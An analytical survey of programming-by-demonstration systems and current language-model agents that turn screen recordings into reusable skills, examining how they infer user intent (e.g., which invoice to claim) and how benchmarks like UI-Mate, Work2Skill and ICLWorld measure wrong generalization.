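Brad Myers and Richard McDaniel had worked with both approaches. Over 15 years, their group at Carnegie Mellon University built more than a dozen systems that learn from demonstrations, according to a chapter in *Your Wish is My Command* (Lieberman, 2001). Their retrospective with David Wolber, *Programming by Example* (the same main title as Halbert's 1984 work), argues that a system needs enough intelligence to generalize correctly and enough feedback to keep the user in control. By their test, a system makes inferences if it can do the wrong thing when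 the user has made no mistake. Without inference, a careful user always gets the right result but has to make every decision.

The drawing editor Topaz left most generalization to its users. They generalized a recorded script through dialog boxes, for example by making a step apply to whatever object was selected when the script ran. Topaz made only one generalization automatically. If a script created an object and then changed it, Topaz inferred that later runs should change the newly created object, and this was almost never wrong.

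Wolber's Pavlov, a tool for making animations, could generalize from one example using fixed rules. If moving one slider five pixels moved another nine, Pavlov inferred that the second should always move 9/5 as far as the first, as a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter requires. The user chose the conditions for triggering a response. For example, when a user dragged a bullet onto a target, Pavlov listed the relationships it detected between them, such as overlap, and the user picked the one that should be the trigger.

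Fixed rules like Pavlov's are fairly easy to build, and users can eventually learn them all. But Myers and McDaniel point out that if a system can infer only a few behaviors, it might be better to list them in a menu, so the user can choose one without any risk of a wrong guess. Inference is easier to justify when the behavior is too complicated for a menu. Gamut, the group's most ambitious system, learned the rules of games from several examples. When a new example skipped actions that Gamut had learned earlier, Gamut made those actions conditional. Users could also highlight relevant objects as hints.

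Asking users to confirm each inference worked less well. Peridot, a 1987 system for designing parts of user interfaces, had about 50 rules for guessing how shapes should line up, and it asked a yes-or-no question before applying one. People tended to answer yes every time because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing. Making a system more intelligent could also create a problem, because once it made a few clever inferences, users expected it to understand as much as a person would.

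So Myers and McDaniel's experience suggests using inference when one reading is nearly always right, as in Topaz, or when users couldn't easily specify the behavior themselves, as in Gamut. Picking the invoice for an expense claim doesn't fit either case very well, because several readings are plausible and the user could state the right one in a few words if she knew the system needed it. For that choice, showing the user a list of options, as Pavlov does, seems better than guessing without asking.

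### Why the systems did not spread

Lau, who had worked on SMARTedit, CoScripter and Sheepdog, wrote in 2008 that no programming by demonstration technology had yet been widely adopted. She considered usability a critical barrier and drew five guidelines from what had gone wrong.

Sheepdog learned system administration tasks from several experts' demonstrations. For example, it could combine recordings of experts fixing the network settings of Windows laptops in different offices into one procedure that worked whatever the original settings were. It used a type of hidden Markov model, a statistical model that here represented the procedure as a network of steps, where the information on the screen affected which step came next. This let Sheepdog learn conditions, which SMARTedit could not.

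Lau's first guideline is to detect failure and fail gracefully. If a SMARTedit user made a slip while demonstrating, or wanted something that SMARTedit's language couldn't express, no candidate would fit all the examples. SMARTedit then made no predictions, and the user had to start again, probably without knowing why. CoScripter's failures were harder to notice. If it misread one line, the rest of the script could go wrong, and CoScripter would still report that it had finished successfully. Lau observed that few users watched closely enough to catch this.

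She also recommends making the system easy to correct. When Sheepdog learned something wrong, the only remedy was to record another demonstration and retrain it. SMARTedit's users complained that they had to give more examples because they couldn't edit a rule directly, for example to set the font size to 12.

Lau's third guideline is to encourage trust with a model users can understand. She notes that 99% accuracy isn't good enough if the other 1% can be destructive. SMARTedit described making text bold as setting the "CharWeight" to 1, and users complained that such instructions were arcane. CoScripter's designers chose plain English so that users could read a script and trust that it wouldn't do anything unexpected. Sheepdog had no readable description at all, so users could find out what a procedure would do only by running it. The administrators it was meant for worried that a procedure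 they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk.

The fourth guideline is to allow partial automation. Early versions of Sheepdog treated everything that happened on the screen as part of the task, so an instant message arriving mid-task could make the procedure fail. Users also have knowledge about their work that the system lacks, and they want to make their own changes without disrupting the rest of the procedure.

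Finally, designers should consider how valuable the automation seems to the user. People didn't want to switch to a separate text editor for a quick edit, and some CoScripter users said that finding the right script took longer than doing the job by hand. In the SMARTedit study, new users needed about 15 repetitions before teaching the system became faster than working by hand, while two of the researchers needed five. Paynter (2000), in *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration*, tested a system called Familiar and found that people could use it but tended to choose it only when other tools were unsuitable or unavailable.

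Lau's paper is short and relies on user studies and informal feedback. It doesn't measure how much each problem contributed to the field's failure to spread, and it is more convincing as a list of problems than as an explanation of that failure. FlashFill also complicates the explanation, because it spread even though users can't read its programs. But it worked inside a program people already used, took a few seconds to try and showed its results immediately, which fits Lau's point about perceived value.

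### Assumptions that language-model agents have dropped

SMARTedit, WebRobot and FlashFill all searched a small, fixed language of procedures. SMARTedit's language had no conditions. WebRobot's couldn't select elements with either of two labels, so it failed on a sports site that marked some matches "match" and others "match highlight". Neither system could have learned to submit a claim only if it was under £500. A language-model agent can write that rule, and almost any other, in a sentence. But it has no complete list of candidate procedures. SMARTedit could add up the votes of every procedure still in its version space, whereas a language model that writes one skill may never have considered the procedure the user intended.

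SMARTedit and WebRobot also required exact consistency with the demonstration. They rejected any candidate that failed to reproduce even one step, so a single slip could ruin a recording. Lau and colleagues suggested giving inconsistent candidates a small probability instead of removing them, but left this for future work. A language model can disregard a misclick, and an agent like Codex can reach the same result by a different route. But exact consistency guaranteed that any procedure WebRobot proposed would at least reproduce what the user had demonstrated. A skill written by a language model has no such guarantee unless the agent tests it against the recording.

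## How do language-model agents turn a recording into a procedure?

Most current agents first convert the recording into text. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, uses the screenshots around each click to describe what the user did. The later stages work largely from these descriptions. The descriptions already contain many of the agent's guesses about what the user meant, even though they read like a record of the demonstration.

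### From clicks to descriptions

The recorder receives a click as a pair of screen coordinates, so the system must first identify what was at that point. WorkRecorder, the recorder in *Work2Skill*, checks the accessibility tree, which is a structured list of on-screen elements, such as buttons and links, that many programs provide for screen readers. Several elements may cover the same point, such as a table, one of its rows and a link in that row. WorkRecorder favors interactive elements and smaller ones, and it can flag uncertain matches for review.

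This usually identifies the control but not why the user chose it. If the user clicked a link called "INV-2207", the tree would supply that name, which will be useless next month. The word "Unpaid" is in a different cell, although the model may still see it in the screenshot. The user sees little at this stage. According to Anthropic, Claude's capture bar counts the steps as it records them, but the user can't learn from a count what Claude thinks each step was for.

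Next, the system removes noise. *ShowUI-Aloha* combines keystrokes into words, joins each press and release into one click, and applies each Backspace, so the log keeps only the final version of the text. This removes typing errors but not stray steps, such as opening the wrong invoice.

ShowUI-Aloha has the model describe each click from a full screenshot, a close-up with a red X on the target, and a summary of up to three earlier steps. The model writes down what is on the screen, what the user was trying to do, what the action was and what should happen next. In one example, it writes that the user "intends to perform a search using the taskbar". The model works through the recording in order, so if a user clicked an invoice and later filled in an expense claim for it, the model would have to give a reason for the click before it had described the claim.

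The agent usually decides which invoice the user meant when it describes the click in words. "Click the top invoice", "click the unpaid invoice" and "click Acme's newest invoice" all describe the March click accurately, and the model may write "top" only because that is the easiest way to point to a row. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, the model records the screen state, the intent, the action and the visual cues that identify each target. If an agent follows a cue from March's screen in April, the cue becomes a data description, because it determines which invoice the agent clicks.

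Descriptions of typing can generalize too. In *OmegaUse-SOP*, Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) present a system for professional software that might describe typing a name as "type the project name into the project-name field". Replacing a particular name with "the project name" turns a constant into a parameter, although they say that this stage only adds meaning to the recorded actions and does not infer a different workflow. The same change would be right for the file name "Acme-March" but wrong for "Office" if the user always files claims there.

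### Grouping the steps and deciding what varies

The agent then divides the list of steps into subtasks, using a model or fixed rules depending on the system. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) start a new subtask when the user moves to a new page or part of the screen, or switches from navigating to entering data. They found that grouping steps helped an agent with vaguely worded tasks. Grouping also affects how the agent generalizes later, because it suggests which steps belong together if the agent has to repeat part of the task.

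Xing and colleagues also label each group by type. "Process" means reusable interface actions such as clicking and scrolling, "input" means data specific to the user, and "output" means navigation or a change to the whole page. The agent is supposed to use these labels to decide which steps to keep and which values to adapt. For the expense claim, typing the file name would count as input, but clicking the invoice would look like a reusable action, even though the choice of row has to change. "Office" might count as input if the user typed it and as a reusable action if the user picked it from a menu.

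Systems differ most in who decides which values vary. Xiao and colleagues leave this to the user, who marks recorded values as variables and adds rules that the recording couldn't show, such as which settings to verify after changing them. Some rules come from experts and others from studying failed runs. For an expense claim, the user could write "always choose the unpaid invoice" or "don't submit claims of £500 or more without approval". Marking values and writing rules is a lot of work for one monthly claim, but Xiao and colleagues built the system for engineers who simulate solar-power plants, and they say that professional procedures can have hundreds of steps.

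*AppAgent-Claw* (2026) suggests which typed values might change, and a reviewer confirms which ones an agent can safely replace in later runs. The reviewer can be a person or another agent, so the user may never see the decision. Only text can vary, while the recorded sequence of actions stays fixed. The review would therefore cover whether "Acme-March" should change, but not which invoice to click.

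Codex and Claude choose how to interpret each step, using any help the user gave before or during the recording, and only then show the user the finished skill.

### DemoCUA: following a demonstration on a live screen

UI-Mate's component for learning from demonstrations, DemoCUA, keeps the structure of the recording and consults it throughout the run. It represents a demonstration d as an ordered list of N subtasks:

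d = (s₁, …, s_N), where sₙ = (ℓₙ, vₙ, uₙ)

Here ℓₙ is the goal of subtask n, vₙ is a criterion for telling when it is complete, and uₙ is a list of descriptions of the actions the user took. For the expense claim, one subtask might look like this:

- **Goal (ℓ):** Download the invoice from the supplier portal.
- **Completion criterion (v):** The invoice is saved under the supplier's name and the month.
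- **Actions (u):** Click the top invoice in the list. Click "Download". Enter the supplier and month as the file name.

The descriptions contain no coordinates, so the agent has to find each target on the current screen.

A pointer tracks the current subtask. The agent sees every subtask's goal, marked as done, current or still to do, but sees the criterion and actions only for the current one. In one example, a recording of 323 actions in a game-development program becomes seven subtasks, and the agent sees 72 action descriptions for the current one. The Tencent team found that showing the whole demonstration at once could make the model lose track of its progress and follow steps from later stages.

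When the screenshot meets the completion criterion, the agent reports that the subtask is complete, and the pointer moves:

nₜ₊₁ = min(nₜ + 1, N) if the agent reports completion, and nₜ₊₁ = nₜ otherwise

The pointer never moves back or skips to another branch, so a loop has to appear as repeated subtasks, or the agent has to work out the repetition within one subtask. In a pilot on ten tasks similar to the demonstrated ones, demonstrations helped on balance when the demonstrated segment was repeated once for each item in the new task, although the results weren't yet stable. Similarly, a condition such as "large claims need approval" has to be in the wording of a subtask, or the agent has to know it already.

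The most important rule in DemoCUA is that the live screenshot overrides the demonstration. The model receives the user's instruction, the recent history, the screenshot and the current part of the workflow, but DemoCUA calls the workflow "a prior, not a target". If a button clicked in the demonstration has moved, the agent should look for it. If the subtask is already complete, the agent should move on.

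A model trained only on matching demonstrations could learn to copy the next step without looking at the screen. The team therefore trained UI-Mate on three kinds of example:

- The workflow matches the screen, and the model follows it. These are the majority.
- Some steps don't match, and the model corrects them using the screenshot.
- The workflow is irrelevant, and the model ignores it.

The team also left minor actions, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, out of the training workflows but still expected the model to perform them, which required it to look at the screen. In actual use, the model gets the complete list of actions.

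The team also scored practice runs partly on how closely the order of the agent's subtasks matched the demonstration, and used quality scores to filter the training data. This should reduce skipped steps, but it could also teach the model to keep an order that the user chose arbitrarily.

The screenshot rule applies when the demonstration conflicts with the screen, but a wrong generalization may not cause a conflict. In April, the portal's list still has a top invoice, so "click the top invoice" fits the screen. None of the three kinds of training example covers a workflow that fits the screen but not the user's intention. The agent might notice that the top invoice is marked "Paid" and realize that claiming for it makes no sense, but that correction would come from its knowledge of invoices or from an instruction to claim for the unpaid one.

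Users of the UI-Mate app can see and revise the workflow before a run. The app stores their edits separately from the model's text, so neither overwrites the other. Users also attach a saved workflow to each task themselves, which avoids having the agent load a skill at the wrong time. A demonstration improved UI-Mate's scores, but the main tests used demonstrations of the same tasks the agent then performed.

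### Work2Skill: writing instructions that replace the recording

Work2Skill, from October 2026, turns the recording into a written skill, and the agent that later performs the task isn't given the recording. The model that writes the skill is itself an agent. It can read the list of actions, open screenshots, and sample frames from the video, choosing what to inspect next as it goes. If a click is unclear, it can look at the click's target and then at a later frame to see what changed. Because it inspects the evidence and writes the skill in the same conversation, it can return to the recording if it finds a gap while drafting.

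In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote a skill from a recording of a restaurant booking. It looked at 22 screenshots and sampled the two-and-a-half-minute video twice. Then it wrote a draft, read it, revised it and read it again.

Revision was probably less common than this example suggests. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.2 file writes per task across 64 office and everyday tasks. Every completed run needs at least one write, so at most about a fifth of the runs could have included a second draft. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model, averaged 1.06 writes and sampled the video about once in all 64 tasks.

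A written policy tells the model how to generalize. The model should identify buttons and fields by their meaning instead of their coordinates, keep formulas, thresholds and rules for selecting items, and avoid turning one observed layout or value into a general requirement. It should also replace names, dates, file names and similar values with inputs from the new task, "when they are inputs rather than reusable constants". This advice is sensible, but the model still has to decide which values are inputs. The warning about layouts is a reason not to write "take the top invoice", but it doesn't help the model choose between "take the unpaid invoice" and "take the newest invoice".

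The model also receives the written task instruction that the demonstrator was following, which states part of the user's intent. The policy treats this instruction as the goal and the recording as fallible evidence. For the restaurant task, the instruction was to book a table for ten at Cotogna, look up three other restaurants in the Scranton area as fallbacks, save the top two as favorites, and confirm the booking with a note. From the recording alone, the model would have had to infer why the user looked at three other restaurants and saved two of them.

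Where the instruction and the recording differ, the policy is to follow the instruction. The skill should include lasting changes only if the task requires them. If the instruction says to claim for an invoice and the recording shows the user also archiving it afterwards, the skill would leave out the archiving. This is a good way to remove stray steps, but it would also remove a habit that the user demonstrated and didn't think to mention.

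The finished restaurant skill generalizes the recording only in part. It turns the restaurant, date, party size and note into inputs. It also lists the area for fallback restaurants as an input, but later tells the agent to look through the "ranked Scranton-area results" and count only restaurants with a Scranton-area location. If a user wanted fallbacks in Philadelphia, the agent would get contradictory instructions.

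"Top two" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to ratings, distance or the user's own taste. The skill's instructions are to use a ranking such as "Top Rated" if the task specifies no other, and to save the first two suitable restaurants. This reading is reasonable, but the others are missing from the skill.

Before finishing, the model has to pass an automatic check. The check confirms that the model read the task, gave the skill a valid name, a description and some content, and reread each file after writing it. It also warns about timestamps, fixed coordinates and file locations on a particular computer. *Work2Skill* states that these checks don't establish whether the skill is correct. For example, a skill containing the instruction "claim for the top invoice" would pass even if that instruction were wrong.

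The model also doesn't run the skill before saving it. Testing the skill against the recording, as WebRobot does, could catch a skill that failed to reproduce the demonstration, but "claim for the top invoice" would pass that test too.

An agent using the skill receives its text with a note that the skill is advisory and that the user's current instruction takes priority. This would probably resolve the conflict over Philadelphia. But if April's instruction is just "submit this month's claim", it doesn't specify an invoice, so the agent has to rely on the skill. Work2Skill's skills improved scores in its tests, including those with changed requirements.

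### The four choices in the invoice recording

The table applies this process to the four choices in the March recording, assuming that the user said nothing about them and that the agent writes a skill.

| Choice | Where the agent makes it | What it relies on | What the user might see in the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which invoice to claim for | Describing the click | The screenshot and the model's guess about the user's reason | "Open the latest invoice" |
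| Whether the file name changes | Describing the typing or drafting the skill | A general policy on names and dates | "Name the file by supplier and month" |
| Whether the category is always "Office" | Drafting the skill | The model's guess about this user's habits | "Set the category to Office" |
| Whether to submit every claim | Drafting the skill, or during a run if the skill doesn't cover it | General knowledge about expenses, since the recording shows no limit | "Submit the claim" |

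A user who reads the skill can probably check the file name easily. "Open the latest invoice" is harder to check because it accurately describes what the user did in the recording. The missing £500 limit may be the hardest to notice, since the omission leaves no incorrect line in the skill.

### Where the prior comes from

A language-model agent gets much of its prior from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text and other data, and not from weights that designers set by hand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, explains how this could work. Suppose a model has trained on many different tasks and now sees a few examples of a new one. The best prediction averages over the tasks that the examples might represent. For a demonstration d and a new page i, this gives:

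P(o | i, d) = Σ P(o | i, h) P(h | d), summed over every candidate procedure h

Here o is a possible action, such as opening Acme's invoice. This is essentially SMARTedit's vote, except that a language model doesn't list the candidates or calculate the sum. Training makes the model's output approximate the result, and nobody can inspect the weights it gives to "unpaid" and "newest". The argument also applies to an ideal model facing tasks like those in its training, but an expense claim at a particular company may not closely resemble those tasks.

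*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes pretraining as a shift between two priors, one covering only the tasks the model has seen and the other covering the wider range of tasks they came from. Which one dominates depends on how well each fits the training data and how complex it is. If something similar happens with recorded workflows, a model that relies on the first prior might identify a recording as an ordinary expense claim and fill in the usual steps, even where the user did something unusual.

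For ordinary tasks, the prior from pretraining is probably quite good. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language models' priors are close to people's.

The prompt supplies the rest of the prior. Work2Skill's policy of replacing file names with inputs works much like FlashFill's preference for copying text over inserting constants. But FlashFill applied its ranking the same way every time, while a language model has to interpret a policy written in English. Smaller details of wording can matter too. In its GPT-3 experiments on ambiguous examples, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* tested whether label words related to the intended feature would steer the model toward it. A skill's title could have a similar influence, so a user who calls a recording "Claim latest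 invoice" may be choosing a rule without realizing it.

Even if the model has a good prior, it loses information when it writes the skill. If the model gives "unpaid" a probability of only 0.40, as in the earlier example, and then writes "claim for the unpaid invoice", the skill omits the other readings. Under Work2Skill's policy, the model should include a check or state a limitation when the evidence is incomplete, but it has to recognize the uncertainty first. Otherwise the policy specifies "clear imperative language", so a guess at 40% reads the same as a rule the user stated aloud.

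This also makes errors harder to recover from. SMARTedit could offer another guess when the user rejected its first, but a skill contains no alternatives. If "claim for the newest invoice" is wrong in April, an agent that has only the skill must infer a new rule from the user's correction, without knowing which other rules fitted the March recording.

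## How often do current agents generalize a demonstration wrongly?

No one seems to have published a rate for this kind of error. Researchers usually give an agent a demonstration, run it on a task and report how often it succeeds. Their results show that demonstrations help, and a few show agents copying details they should have changed. But suppose a user demonstrates a task by opening an unpaid invoice that happens to be at the top of the list. An agent that learned to look for the unpaid invoice and one that learned to open the top invoice would get the same score on most of these tests, because the agent either repeats the demonstrated task or is told in writing what has changed.

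### What goes into a success rate

Let r be the probability that the agent has learned the intended procedure, and e the probability that it carries out whatever it learned without a slip. Let a be the probability that a wrong procedure happens to give the right result on the test case. If slips are equally likely with right and wrong procedures, then:

P(success) = e × [r + (1 − r) × a]

An agent's success rate alone doesn't show how often it learned the wrong procedure. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time could have learned the right procedure every time but made execution errors in 40% of its runs, in which case more accurate clicking would fix it. More accurate clicking wouldn't help if the agent made no execution errors but learned a wrong procedure 40% of the time, and those procedures never worked. Or half of its procedures could be wrong, with half of those working by luck, and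 execution errors could cause 20% of runs to fail regardless of the procedure, since 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6.

If a test repeats the demonstrated task from the same starting point, every candidate procedure gives the right result, so a = 1, the success rate is e, and the test provides no information about r. A new case lowers a, but often not to zero. In the April example, eight of the 32 candidate procedures produced the right claim. An agent that picked one of the 32 at random and made no slips would pass that test 25% of the time, but would pick the intended procedure only 3% of the time.

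### Tests that repeat the demonstrated task

The main demonstration results in *UI-Mate* are of this kind. The Tencent team took 33 office tasks, each involving three to five applications, and recorded a stronger agent completing each one. They reset each task and ran UI-Mate-27B on it with and without the recording. With the recording, the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 17.2% to 35.4%, and average progress rose from 67.9% to 81.1%. The average run also grew from 173 steps to 216, because agents without a recording often stopped before finishing the task.

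A demonstration can resolve a real ambiguity even in this setting. In one game-development task, the agent had to choose which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed a single copy of the character in one level instead of the reusable template, whose editing window looks almost the same. The demonstration showed the template being opened, and the agent that received it changed the right object. But copying every name and value from these recordings would not cause an agent to make mistakes, since they were all still correct.

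Demonstrations raised UI-Mate's average score on 30 tasks from OSWorld, a general computer-use benchmark, from 40.3% to 65.8%, but lowered its score on four of the tasks. The researchers suggest that the agent may have misapplied the procedure, or that the procedure conflicted with what was on the screen. The average gain is probably larger than a typical user would get, because the researchers chose tasks that UI-Mate had failed without help and that a stronger agent could do.

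For 45 other tasks, the team recorded people doing a related task with different names, values and starting states. Those tasks would test generalization better, but the August 2026 report leaves their results to future work, apart from the ten-task pilot described earlier.

Xing and colleagues also tested agents on the tasks they had demonstrated, but they varied how much the written request revealed. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 Google Slides tasks under five conditions: no demonstration, a flat list of actions, a flat list with type labels, actions grouped into subgoals, and grouped actions with further notes on parameters and expected states. The agent tried each task three times per condition and passed the task if it succeeded at least twice.

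On 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional", the pass rate was 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with either flat list and 90.7% with either grouped version. With the grouped version that included notes, the agent passed six tasks it had failed without a demonstration and failed none it had passed, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). The evidence that grouping beats a flat list is much weaker, since the difference is only two tasks. On 42 tasks with precise descriptions, the pass rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% in every condition.

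These figures measure whether the agent produced an acceptable result, which may not be the one the demonstrator wanted. For "make title and subtitle consistent", the evaluator checked only that the two had the same font size and weight. If a user had demonstrated shrinking the title to match the subtitle, an agent that enlarged the subtitle instead would have passed. This check was reasonable for comparing formats, but an agent could reach a 90.7% pass rate and still misread many preferences.

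The clearest wrong generalizations in the study were on two of the precise tasks. The agent passed all three attempts at each from the description alone, but failed all three with every type of demonstration. Xing and colleagues attribute this to colors or coordinates in the demonstrations that didn't fit the target task. The agent apparently treated these values as constants, although the description was precise and one of the formats let values be marked as parameters. The two tasks are about 5% of the 42, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how common such mismatches are, because the study wasn't designed to measure them.

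### Tests that state the change in words

Other researchers demonstrate one task and test the agent on another, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did for phone agents in *LearnAct*. In tests on recorded data, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one demonstration of a similar task in the same app, and its accuracy rose from 19.3% to 51.7%. In a live test, their method raised the success rate of UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a small model built for operating software, from 18.1% to 32.8%.

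In 49 of the 251 recorded test tasks, the screens closely resembled those in the demonstration but the actions did not. An agent that copies the demonstration is especially likely to go wrong on these tasks, because the screens look familiar. The 51.7% figure covers all the tasks, so it doesn't separate these cases from ones where copying would work.

*Work2Skill* tests reuse more directly. It changes the requirements of each of the 64 office and everyday tasks for which it already had skills. For example, a flight to New York on a Friday evening with a seat on the left becomes a flight to Philadelphia on a Tuesday morning with a seat on the right. The agents had to use the skills written for the original tasks. The paper compares these skills with text from ShowUI-Aloha and from Demo2Tutorial, which turns recordings into software tutorials. The table gives each model's score out of 100 on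 the altered tasks without guidance, and how much each type of guidance changed it.

| Model | No guidance | Work2Skill | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.45 | +8.30 | +2.05 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.30 | +3.93 | −0.64 | −1.86 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.94 | +8.64 | −1.75 | +3.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.80 | +8.45 | +4.17 | +2.86 |

Work2Skill's skills helped all four models. With them, GPT-5.5 fully completed 46.9% of the altered tasks, up from 37.5%, and Opus 4.8 completed 54.7%, up from 45.3%. On the original tasks, the skills raised the four models' scores by 4.7 to 10.5 points, so they kept most of their benefit on the altered tasks. This suggests that the skills didn't mainly preserve the names and dates in the recordings.

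The score fell in four of eight cases with the other systems' guidance. These drops were all under two points and could be noise. They could also come from leftover details of the original task, since the ShowUI-Aloha text listed the demonstrated actions. The scores don't show how many runs used a value from the original task where they needed a new one.

The bigger limitation is that each new instruction stated what had changed. For example, one original task was to pick the three largest positions on a betting site, and the altered task was to pick the two smallest. The agent didn't need to infer from the recording whether the user cared about large positions, because the new instruction specified the smallest ones. So the test shows that a skill can help an agent use the app without stopping it from following new instructions.

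### When the rule is only in the demonstration

The best evidence on whether agents can learn a rule from a demonstration alone comes from *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which includes 110 computer-use tasks and 50 robot tasks built around arbitrary rules. In one task, the agent has to rewrite three customers' notifications and send them back. Depending on the version, it should capitalize only the first letter, everything except the first letter, or the first letter of every word. The goal and starting screen are the same in all three versions, so an agent that acts on habit can satisfy at most one. The agent either reads the rule as text or watches a video of someone applying it without explaining it.

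When learning from video, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 81.8% of computer-use tasks with new data, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 77.3%. Four weaker models succeeded on 14.5% to 29.1%. When three models weren't given the rule, their success rates on a sample of 37 tasks fell to between 3% and 8%.

To separate learning from copying, Liu and colleagues tested each agent on 13 easy tasks, first in the exact situation from the video and then with new data in the same application. The four weaker models' success rate fell from 84.6% to 46.2%, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropping from nine tasks to two. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra dropped only from 13 tasks each to 12 and 11. When the six models had the rule as text, their average success hardly changed with the new data, so the new data wasn't harder in itself. The weaker models had evidently often repeated the demonstrated actions without learning the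 rule.

That 38-point drop may be the closest thing to a measured rate of wrong generalization, though it covers four models and 13 tasks. It also concerns the crudest form of the error, in which an agent fails to generalize at all and, for example, looks for last month's customers. An agent that takes the newest invoice makes a subtler error by following a sensible rule that is wrong for this user.

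The researchers also asked each agent a multiple-choice question about the rule after it had watched the video and before it acted. They asked it in a separate branch of the conversation so that the answer couldn't influence the run. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the computer-use questions correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the runs. There were 37 tasks with three rules each, so it answered 108 of 111 questions correctly and succeeded in 64 of 111 runs. This means at least 44 of the 47 failures followed a correct answer. The gap was wider with robots, where 98.0% of the answers were correct and 19.6% of the runs succeeded.

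Liu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is execution. This is clearly right for robots, where the agent often knew which block to move but couldn't place it. The evidence is less decisive for computer use, because a multiple-choice question includes the correct rule among its options and the agent only has to recognize it. Someone who clicks the newest invoice out of habit might still pick "the unpaid one" from a list, because on reading the list they notice a distinction they hadn't thought about.

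The partial scores are consistent with this explanation. On the harder computer-use tasks, a failed run earned partial credit only if the agent had correctly completed the step that depended on the rule. On easy tasks, a failed run earned credit for each item the agent handled correctly. Across the main computer-use tests, only 26.9% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs earned partial credit. In the rest, the agent may have misclicked, got lost before the relevant step, or applied a different rule from the one it would have chosen in the quiz.

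Success on the same task also varied with the rule. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 28 of the 37 tasks under one set of rules and 18 under each of the other two. It succeeded under all three sets on 14 tasks. Some rules are probably harder to carry out, and with one run per rule, some of the variation is chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that success also depends on how well a rule fits the agent's existing preferences and the cues on the screen. When labeling the difficulty of programming problems, agents followed rules based on the number of examples shown more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even.

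Rules about which items to select are the closest to the invoice choice. Across all six models and both types of task, the success rate for these rules was 4.5 points lower with video than with text. The gap was 9.6 points for rules about which procedure to follow, but text had no advantage for formatting rules. This makes sense because a viewer can see how a finished title is formatted but has to work out why someone clicked a particular row.

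Each ICLWorld video is meant to convey one rule, though, and the agent has to find it. When a user picks an invoice that is both the newest and the only unpaid one, the recording fits two rules (pick the newest invoice, or pick the unpaid one), so even a perfect score on ICLWorld wouldn't show which rule an agent would choose.

### Which reading a model prefers

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, the 2023 GPT-3 study described earlier, provides a method for finding out. Each prompt held 16 labeled texts that fitted two rules. In one case, the texts labeled 1 were positive movie reviews and those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The researchers then tested the model on texts where the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. For each rule h, they calculated:

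h-accuracy = (number of test cases where f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test cases)

Here f(x) is the label the model gave to text x, and h(x) is the label the rule would give. Because there are only two labels and the rules disagree on every case, the two rules' accuracies add up to 100%. A score of 80% for sentiment means the model followed sentiment on 80% of the cases and topic on the other 20%. Neither answer counts as an error, because the examples don't determine which rule the user had in mind.

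The preferences depended on the model. When comparing two pieces of text, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions relied more on the texts' meaning. So a user who upgrades to a new model could find that it generalizes differently from the same examples.

On average, the instruction-trained model initially followed the less usual rule in 30.5% of cases. Adding a written instruction raised this by 24.2 percentage points. Replacing eight examples, half of the total, with ones that fitted only the less usual rule raised it by 21.1 points, so the model still followed the intended rule only about half the time. Meaningful label words were very effective for some rules. Labeling texts "government" and "fiction" instead of 1 and 0 raised the model's use of that distinction from 28.7% to 95.5%, but labeling them "short"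 and "long" didn't help it attend to length.

These were old models classifying short texts, and nothing here measures how often a current agent misreads a recording. Two later studies cover related questions, but neither used demonstrations of a task. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, note that language models often answer an ambiguous request by adopting one interpretation without saying so. The 2026 study by Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, described earlier, measured which assumption models make when a person's ranking of items doesn't settle a choice.

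*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, includes a small example suggesting that models can still misread a user's intent after seeing a demonstration. The developers asked an awkwardly worded Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples in the prompt, the model gave the number of eggs. With one example question and answer, it gave the breeding season, and with two, it gave the incubation time. This is a single case, but each answer fits a different reading of the question.

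### A test with one recording and two readings

The GPT-3 method is fairly easy to apply to recordings. The tester needs one recording, two interpretations that fit it, and a new case where they lead to different actions. A single recording in this test has two right answers, depending on the user, whereas ICLWorld pairs three recordings with one situation and each recording has its own right answer.

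For the invoice example, the tester would use the March recording and compare two readings of it, "unpaid" and "newest". The April page should also keep the "top" and "from Acme" readings out of the way, so that each of the four leads to a different row. Sorting the list by amount makes this possible:

| Row | Supplier | Date | Amount | Status | Reading that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
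| 1 | Stationery firm | April 2 | £460 | Paid | Top |
| 2 | Courier | April 28 | £390 | Paid | Newest |
| 3 | Acme | April 9 | £310 | Paid | From Acme |
| 4 | Caterer | April 15 | £240 | Unpaid | Unpaid |

The agent gets the March recording and turns it into a skill. In April, the tester asks it only to submit this month's claim, since mentioning the unpaid invoice would give the answer away. The tester then records which invoice the agent attached. If the agent chose the caterer's invoice and typed £420 as the amount, it followed the "unpaid" reading but made an execution error, and the tester can count the two separately. Runs in which the agent asks a question or gives up need their own category.

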